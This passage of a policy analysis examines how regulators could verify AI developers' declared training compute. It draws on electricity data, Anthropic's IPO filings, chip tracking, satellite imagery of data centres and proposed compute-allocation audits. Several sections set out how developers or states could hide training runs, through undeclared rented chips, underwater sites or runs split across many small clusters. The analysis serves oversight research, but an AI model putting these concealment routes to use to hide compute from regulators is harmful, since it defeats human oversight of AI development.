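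The electricity reading has to cover the right machines over the right dates. A monthly bill for a whole data centre would combine the training run with everything else in the building. Electricity use is also a better measure of how long the chips ran than of how efficiently they worked, because a chip waiting for data still draws power. A meter reading could therefore reveal that a developer had declared only half its GPU-hours, but converting hours to FLOP would still depend on the utilisation the developer declared.

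Checkers can also estimate a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of older models whose compute is known, since performance generally improves with compute, but the estimate can be badly wrong. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 outperformed other open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A checker who assumed that V3 needed as much compute as Llama would have got a figure more than eleven times the declared one and suspected fraud, even though DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another.

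Better algorithms and distillation both raise a model's scores without adding much to its own training compute. A surprisingly good score is therefore a reason to ask how the developer achieved it. The developer may have used a large teacher model whose compute the declared figure leaves out.

### Deciding what belongs in the total

Whether to count the teacher model is a question of definition, since DeepSeek reported V3's own training and said what it had excluded. Casper and colleagues want regulators to settle such questions in advance and propose seven principles for doing so. The main one is to count everything a project spent, which would include teacher models, data preparation and the versions that the developer trained and discarded.

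According to Casper and colleagues, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large technology companies set up, would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations. They argue that this would let developers move much of their spending into exempt categories. By Denain and Wu's estimate, an accurate report of only OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would have omitted about 90% of its research compute spending.

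The other principles are mostly meant to make a broad count workable. Developers could leave out openly available models and data that they obtained free from others. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then excluding it from the count, regulators could still include anything the company itself had released in the previous six months or so. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but they would have to file an itemised report that an auditor could check. Regulators would update the rules regularly.

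Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute. Paying people to write training data costs a lot of money but takes no compute, while generating it with a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute. With a single threshold, a developer could choose whichever approach kept it below the limit. Each measure can also serve as a check on the other. A company that buys answers from another firm's model may not know how much compute they took, but it will have an invoice for them.

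Researchers disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data, because counting them might discourage developers from doing them. *Training Compute Thresholds* warns against exempting safety training, since it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and would make developers justify each exemption in writing. A rule without this exemption is easier to apply, because an inspector can count chip-hours without deciding what they were for.

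The same study is more lenient about combined models. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and merges them into one mixture of experts, the total could be 10^25 or 10^26, depending on the rule. The study recommends counting only the largest of the ten, for simplicity. It acknowledges that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but reports no known evidence that this would become common. The main principle of Casper and colleagues would count all ten.

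### What Anthropic's accounts show

Company accounts, by contrast, start with everything the company spent, including spending on work that no model declaration would cover. Few developers of advanced AI publish accounts of their own, but Anthropic had to do so before selling shares to the public.

A US company that wants to list its shares files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Anthropic left the total of its future computing commitments out of its first public filing on 26 October 2026. The total appeared a week later, after the company submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the amended filing put the commitments at $895.4 billion. By the time the shares went on sale in November, the figure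 was about $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

The first filing also had no results for the third quarter, and some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, since the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier. He expected the next amendment to include the results, and it did.

The accounts are fairly informative about total spending on computing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), citing an earlier draft, reported that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. US rules require an independent auditor to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, but companies can include figures for part of a year without a full audit. The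 2025 total therefore has stronger backing than the 2026 figure.

The accounts contain much less information about training. Tom's Hardware calculated its minimum of 66% for training, research and internal use by subtracting the cost of serving users from the $8.95 billion. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Anthropic's Claude models cost at most an estimated $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 leaves $1.2 billion, so spending in this category grew about fivefold in a year.

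Nobody outside Anthropic can break down the $5.93 billion any further. It includes final runs, failed experiments and Anthropic's engineers using Claude to write code. The filing describes chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but gives neither the share of each nor the electrical power they use, so there is no reliable way to convert the money into FLOP. If all of it paid for H100s at $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, and utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the total would be between 1.4 × 10^27 and 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even the low figure is enough for 140 runs at the EU threshold, and the estimate doesn't show how many runs there were or how large each one was.

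The total is still useful as a ceiling. If a developer declared training runs that cost $1 billion in a period when its accounts showed $6 billion of research compute, an official could ask what the other $5 billion paid for. A parent company's accounts also normally include the subsidiaries it controls. If a developer rented 30,000 undeclared chips abroad through a subsidiary, at $2 an hour, it would pay about $526 million a year, and the group's accounts should include that cost. But at a company spending at Anthropic's rate, it would be about 3% of the compute bill, and the published total would not look unusual.

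A financial auditor could find an invoice for rented chips, because auditors compare the accounts with contracts, bills and payments to check that the company has recorded its costs properly. But they have no reason to ask whether the chips trained a model or answered customers' questions, as long as the company has put the cost under the right heading.

For the same reason, accounts are poor evidence that a company has held back from training a model. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The delay may not have lowered its computing bill, because chips that are not training one model can run something else at the same cost.

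### Losses and commitments that look like spending

Some of the largest numbers in the prospectus have little to do with computing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about nine times its compute bill. The Hindustan Times reports that $72.4 billion of this came from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The company's operating loss, which reflects the cost of running the business, was $693 million.

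Profit figures can also depend on which costs a company leaves out. Before the amended filing, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, which on revenue of $16.8 billion would be a profit of about $1.8 billion. The filing then showed an operating loss of $567 million. Both could be accurate, because companies have some freedom to choose which costs an "adjusted" figure excludes. An official comparing developers would need the unadjusted figures.

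The $900.9 billion in commitments is a total of future obligations for computing and infrastructure, which Anthropic will use to serve customers as well as to train models. IBTimes UK reports that some of the spending falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Reuters, reporting an earlier total of at least $518 billion, said Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of it whether or not it used the capacity. A payment under such a contract therefore doesn't show that the company used the computing power it reserved.

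Some of the capacity may never be built. Several of Anthropic's suppliers rely on borrowed money to buy chips and build data centres. Anthropic warned investors that if this financing became unavailable, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (quoted in *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, The Business Times, 2026). The plans also assume rapid growth. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

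Plans can also understate how much computing power a developer will use. In the third quarter Anthropic took on an additional $5 billion in computing costs, much of it for short-term capacity. A government that predicted Anthropic's computing power from its long-term contracts would have missed that increase.

### When the supplier is also an investor

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. They and Microsoft also resell Claude and compete with Anthropic. Critics call these investments circular, because the money can go to the developer and come back as payment for the investor's chips. Such arrangements are legal and can make commercial sense, but they make it harder to work out how much compute a dollar figure represents.

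Estimates of computing based on spending can be wrong when a developer receives cloud credits. A credit entitles a customer to use a provider's computers without paying cash, and a provider can offer credits in exchange for shares. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in credits and values them at $4 per GPU-hour when the market price is $2. The developer receives 250 million GPU-hours, but a checker who divides $1 billion by the market price will expect 500 million. If the developer instead receives free computing that it never records as a cost, the checker's estimate will be too low.

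Reselling can have a similar effect. A cloud company that sells Claude takes a share of the revenue, and Anthropic records that share under sales and marketing. If the same company charged less for its chips and took a larger share of sales, Anthropic's compute bill would fall without any change in the chips it used. An official would need to see the contracts to notice this.

A checker can also look at suppliers' accounts, which record a developer's compute spending as revenue, but the largest deals are the hardest to trace. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, found that Anthropic's arrangements with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' filings only as part of much larger totals. The smaller deal with SpaceX is easier to trace because SpaceX's prospectus describes a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data-centre clusters until May 2029. At $3 an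 hour, that would rent about 570,000 H100s around the clock. The actual number depends on which chips SpaceX supplies and at what price, but an official could compare the estimate with what Anthropic declared.

The supplier's records are less independent when the supplier owns part of the customer. For example, a cloud company that confirms a developer's bill may also have an interest in the developer's share price.

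### What the SEC's review adds

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, which allowed the share sale to go ahead. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 each for 980 million shares, about $81 billion in total. Effectiveness does not mean that the SEC has found the filing accurate, and US law forbids a company to suggest that it does. SEC staff review whether a company has told investors what they need to know, but they do not inspect its data centres.

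The risk of lawsuits is the stronger deterrent. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Investors can recover at most the offering price of the shares, so the theoretical maximum for Anthropic's sale is about $81 billion, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million.

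That liability covers misstatements that matter to investors. If Anthropic had understated its compute bill by $3 billion, buyers could argue that they had paid too much for their shares. But if it had told a regulator that a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.8 × 10^25, the difference might not affect the share price, and the figure would probably not be in the prospectus.

Most other leading developers do not publish comparable accounts. OpenAI has filed confidentially with the SEC and postponed its listing until at least 2027, so officials may already hold figures that the public cannot see. Google publishes audited accounts, but they cover the whole company, not Google DeepMind alone.

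## Finding computers and training runs that nobody declared

A company's accounts can show that it paid for more computing than it declared, but not where the machines are. Anyone training a large model has to buy or rent chips, then house, power and cool them. Other firms keep records of some of these steps, and satellites can photograph others.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that the proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute.

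### Compute providers and their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so much of the evidence about their training runs is in other companies' billing systems. Heim, Fist and colleagues write in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a compute provider knows at least whom it bills and has basic technical data on how its hardware is running. They think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from a model serving users, and to estimate how much compute the run took, without looking at the customer's code or data. But a provider without access to the code and data could not confirm which data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

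The name on a bill may not identify the real customer. In the earlier example, a developer rents 30,000 undeclared chips through a foreign subsidiary. The provider would have a record of a very large account but might know only the subsidiary as its customer. Banks have the same problem with shell companies, and the law requires them to find out who is behind an account. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar "know your customer" checks for compute providers in 2023. Executive Order 14110 was meant to make US providers identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the checks to cover American customers too, but the order was later revoked.

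Billing records are most useful when one provider hosts a whole training run. If a developer splits the run across several providers, each may see a job too small to report, so somebody has to combine their records. A developer such as Google, which runs its own data centres, may have no outside provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, but the records would then come from the company under suspicion.

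Strict rules in one country could also push developers to rent computing power in another, so Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt them. Developers would have plenty of choice, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*

### Following the chips

Inspectors could instead follow each chip from the factory to its owner. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that an advanced AI chip needs, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print its finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the existing chips once, then use cameras or technology built into the chips to check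 that none went missing.

The first count of chips would have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

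A government with access to sellers' records should be better at finding undeclared computers than researchers using public sources. *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to jointly control the chip supply. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips by checking customer records and spotting large data centres. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000. At 40% utilisation, they could pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law in about ten days. The project's page on *additional research for plan a* calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and says team members had different intuitions about it.

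*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could reveal a site that the chip records missed.

A government could keep its count of chips up to date by requiring owners to report each purchase, transfer and disposal to a registry. It could also require chips to support checks of their approximate location. In one design, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip is still in the expected region, but not which building it is in.

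The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then answer from the approved location. Most chips already in use also lack the firmware the method needs, and they will keep working for years.

### What officials claimed about Kimi K3

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a dispute in July 2026 showed how hard it is to establish where a developer got its computing power. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model good enough to alarm officials in Washington. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported, on the word of the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had almost certainly trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

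The newsletter gives no evidence for this allegation beyond Kratsios's word, and no reply from Moonshot. The allegation could mean either that Moonshot used smuggled chips or that it rented chips abroad. Smuggling would break the export controls, but Transformer describes renting chips abroad as a loophole in them. Congress was considering one bill to close that loophole, the Remote Access Security Act, and another to require location checks on advanced chips. A provider's customer records could show whether Moonshot had rented chips in Thailand, while smuggled chips would have to be found through an inspection or sales documents.

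There is some circumstantial support for the claim. In leaked comments to investors, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. If Chinese chips are that scarce, it is reasonable to ask which chips Moonshot used. But Liang was describing DeepSeek's supply, which does not show how Moonshot obtained its chips.

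Kimi K3's abilities do not settle the question either, because US officials also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, a shortcut that saves compute.

### Electricity and permits

AI chips use a lot of electricity day and night. Most commercial buildings draw much less power at night, so an official with access to a utility's records could look for large loads that hardly vary. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. They cite an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least that size worldwide, few enough to check one by one.

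Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock can draw power as steadily as data centres do, so officials would still have to find out what was inside each site. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, and the largest can draw 500 megawatts. Small data centres are also hard to pick out by their power use, because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to run about 100 H100s.

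Permits can help identify a site. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity. Many applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. But the plans in a permit can change, and many local governments do not put their files online.

Data centres that generate their own power are harder to spot in a utility's records. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran its Memphis site partly on gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines there in aerial photographs. The city's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. The group then published thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat.

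xAI said that its temporary generators complied with the law. The county health department had not required a permit for them because it considered them temporary, and in July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

An outside group had used the images to check an official count without the company's help. The images were good evidence that more than 15 turbines were hot when the camera passed over, but they could not show how long each had been running or whether its electricity was going to a training run.

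Utility records are much less useful against a foreign government, which may own the utility and can refuse to share the data. The government could also build a power plant for a secret site and leave both out of its published statistics.

### What satellites can measure

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. Epoch AI uses commercial images to identify data centres by three features: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then estimates computing power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation, which in simplified form is:

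computer power = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

number of chips = computer power ÷ power used per chip, including its share of the servers and network

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Further analysis suggested that four out of five power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

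Errors may be larger at new sites, because Epoch adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Misidentifying equipment can cause even larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

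The uncertainty grows when an analyst converts power into a number of chips. A building that supplies 100 megawatts to its computers could run about 67,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the number could be anywhere from 48,000 to 93,000. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the analyst also has to know or guess which kind is inside.

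Epoch often fills gaps in its evidence with companies' own statements. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes a note in which Epoch concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operational at one site, based on turbines that looked connected in an image and on earlier posts by Musk. This is a sensible way to build a public database, but an inspector could not use the result to check Musk's number, because Musk was one of the sources.

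Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, up from 15% in November 2025. The 2026 figure could be anywhere between 30% and 79%. Epoch looks mainly for large sites and has covered the United States most thoroughly, so the missing data centres are not necessarily secret. But the database cannot show that no undeclared site exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse satellite images, which makes its findings harder for another group to reproduce.

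Even when Epoch has measured a building well, it may not know who is using it, because developers' arrangements with the companies that own data centres are often secret. Satellite images might easily reveal the building that houses the 30,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example, but they would not show that the developer was using them.

### How large a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. The cooling equipment becomes much less distinctive below that size. The last column of this table is a calculation that assumes H100s at 40% utilisation.

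| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large worldwide | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Under 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | About 8 years |

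A developer with 1,000 chips could therefore pass the EU's threshold within a year at a site that looks like a hotel from above. Those chips would take about eight years to reach the 10^26 FLOP used in the American thresholds, so satellites are a much better check on those thresholds than on the European one.

The 10-megawatt figure depends on one study, in which a program by Joshua Clymer classified buildings in satellite images. It identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four examples are too few to establish a limit. Intelligence agencies may have better images and methods, which could lower the limit, but it could be higher for some designs. Epoch reports that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

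Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that researchers have studied this question too little to be confident. They estimate whether a search would find a site, but not how long it would take.

Researchers have looked closely at the seabed as a place to hide computers. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a training run on 100,000 H100s, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Existing submarine cables can carry that much power, and the sea would take away the heat. Infrared cameras would probably not detect the warmth except in shallow, calm water.

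Repairs would be the main obstacle to hiding a large training run underwater. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix faults by hand. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater for two years with far fewer failures than on land, but none contained the AI chips that such a run would use.

The builders of an underwater data center would be easier to spot than the finished site. The work takes skill in making pressure-resistant hulls, as does building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the necessary power cable. Teague and colleagues consider an underground or disguised site on land more likely. Their advice to watch construction could apply there too, since clearing the land and delivering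 the equipment take months, while a finished building may show little from outside.

### Splitting a run between many small sites

A developer might avoid large sites by splitting a training run across several smaller ones. Chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so developers keep them close together. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others compressed updates that an ordinary internet connection can carry.

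Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculated how far a well-funded developer could get this way under the strictest rules anyone has proposed, a draft international agreement that would make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman kept every site at or below that limit, gave each a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and allowed the run to last about two years. The regulator in this scenario searches actively, using satellite images, power records, internet traffic and inspections.

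| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute in one well-planned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP, the California threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

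Splitting a run wastes compute, because the copies of the model drift apart between updates and compression makes the updates less accurate. Rahman made each network large enough to reach its target despite this loss. In the 10^25 case, the efficiency factor is 37%, so the chips would need about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to achieve what 10^25 would in a single cluster. The last column is still lower than the target in most rows because small sites have little memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. At the California threshold, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on hardware for a model about as good as one trained centrally with a fifth of the compute.

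Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models above every existing or proposed threshold while each site stayed below every proposed limit for monitoring. The evidence is strongest for smaller training runs. Covenant-72B, the largest real run Rahman cites that used these methods, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26. Most of the efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, while the largest scenario has more than 2,000. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP and publishes the simulator so that others can change the assumptions.

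The two-year limit also matters. The $31 million network would complete only about 6.7 × 10^24 operations in six months, which is below the EU's threshold. Rahman writes that six months would still be enough to exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins, and that may be true of the larger networks measured against the lower thresholds.

Under current law, a developer trying to avoid the EU's notice would not need to split a training run across 34 sites. The network in Rahman's calculation has only 544 chips, and neither the EU nor California requires anyone to register a cluster. A single building could hold all the chips and still be too small for a satellite to pick out. Using one building would also be cheaper, since Rahman estimates that splitting the run roughly triples the cost at this scale.

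Distribution makes a much bigger difference at 10^26 FLOP. The roughly 75,000 chips in that scenario would need about 100 megawatts at a single site, which a satellite would probably find. Spread over 4,706 sites, they would draw only about 20 to 25 kilowatts at each.

### Intelligence and purchase records

Rahman expects chip tracking to be one of the best defences, because a distributed run needs more chips than a centralised one, so it is more likely to include registered ones. Rahman also recommends setting a limit on total memory, as well as on computing power, above which owners must register a cluster. Rahman estimates that this would raise the hardware cost of the 10^25 run by about half and require about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Monitoring internet traffic would help very little, because the updates are encrypted and use no more data than a household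 normally does.

More sites also mean more purchases, leases and employees. Rahman rates programmes that reward employees for reporting violations as highly effective against companies but much weaker against states, whose staff are harder for a foreign authority to reach. Rahman argues that financial investigators could easily detect purchases of this size by a private company. That is plausible for a small firm, but $31 million is a minor expense for a large developer, equal to about 15 hours of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. Even the $441 million network would equal only about nine days of that bill. Investigators would have a better chance looking for large numbers of chips delivered to unexplained addresses.

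If a state is hiding the computers, most of the useful information would come from intelligence agencies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classes this work as national technical means, which need little or no access to the suspected country. An agency can intercept messages, recruit someone at a chip distributor or study images sharper than those sold commercially. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a site intelligence could find, because the agencies' abilities are secret and concealment can suppress many of the signals they rely on.

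An agency may also be unable to publish its evidence without exposing a source. Other governments would have to trust its accusation, as Kratsios's audience had to trust his claim about Kimi K3. A short-notice inspection could produce evidence that others could examine, and records at one site of a distributed run might lead to the rest. But some distributed methods keep working after losing several sites, so Rahman advises inspectors to visit the suspected sites at the same time.

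## Checking what known computers are being used for

Inspectors who have found a developer's computers and counted the chips still have to learn what the chips are running. A building where chips are used to answer customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one where they are used to train a new model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that outsiders can verify now or will soon be able to verify. Allocation is harder to verify than amount because the company under inspection holds the fullest record of it.

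### Logging and labelling every job

The AI Futures Project proposed VCAD, the audited report of how a developer divides its computing, in November 2026. Lifland (2026) argued for it in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Dean and Larsen (2026) published a procedure a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

The company would first build a database of all the GPU-hours it uses. Each entry would record the chip type, the time the job ran and the person or account behind it. For a research job, the entry would also identify the code and data and link to any jobs that job launched. An auditor needs those links to trace a chain of jobs back to its origin, because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can also start experiments. For customer use, the entry would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the conversation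 was later used in training. The company would also keep the transcript, unless the customer had a zero-data-retention agreement.

The company would then convert the entries to H100-equivalents, since an hour on one kind of chip can do as much computing as several hours on another, and add them up. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and running existing models to support any of these. The company would also estimate how much hardware was idle because it had broken down, was on standby or had just arrived.

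Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example company, before and after it moves computing away from capabilities work:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other serving of customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
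| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They count the second row as capabilities work, which brings the total for capabilities to 66% before the change and 20% after it.

The company would publish this split, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify it. The report would explain the method, give the conversion ratios between chips, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects the company had labelled as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

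These checks are meant to make a limit on capabilities work enforceable. In the blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from August, instead set minimum shares, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for transparent safety work.

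A cap of either kind is easy to reverse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concede in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could move compute back to capabilities research and cause a spike in progress. A report every two weeks would reveal the move only after it had happened.

### Who would punish a false report

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the split where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, where the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Later the split would move into financial filings or a regulation with stronger penalties.

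In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz gives a reason to doubt the first of these channels. He writes that Anthropic prepared one document to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He was discussing risk reports, which he thinks any developer could game, but a developer could also game a compute report in the same filing.

Financial filings carry more legal risk. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026), the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, warned in October that the agency would act against companies with inadequate AI disclosures. He was concerned with whether investors know what they are buying. A false label on 300 chips might not matter to those investors.

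It is also unclear who could make companies take part. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so an agency might lack the authority to demand these reports. The European Commission's power to request information comes closer to that authority, but the AI Act doesn't limit how a developer divides its compute.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives might lie and that staff might deceive their leadership. They also expect some misreporting that falls short of an outright lie, for example if a company relies on computing outside the log or labels doubtful projects generously. They want companies to state explicitly that they are not doing these things. They think a chief executive who had to stand behind the numbers would order much more internal checking.

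### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their audit is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only reports its split gains little by misstating it. The incentive to mislabel is stronger under a cap, when accuracy matters most, because every capabilities job that the company labels as something else gives it more computing for research than its rivals have.

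They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure of this kind. The figure comes from their argument about how companies might cheat and how auditors could respond. An error rate measured in real audits would be much stronger evidence. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. An official should therefore treat 6% as a target for auditors to test.

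An error of 6% could still be large. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's main reading of its power figures, and 6% of that is about 100,000. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, in about four weeks.

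### What 299 random checks can find

No auditor can investigate every entry in a log that may run to millions, but a random sample can reveal a lot about the rest. Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false. The chance that one randomly chosen record is true is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them are all true is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The auditor therefore finds at least one false record with probability:

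1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, checking 299 of them at random gives a 1 − 0.99^299, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. That chance barely changes with the size of the log, whether it holds a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. If a smaller share of the records is false, more checks are needed for the same chance.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
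|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every false record they examine. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs 598 checks instead of 299. The calculation also assumes that the company cannot know in advance which records will be checked, and cannot alter them once it finds out.

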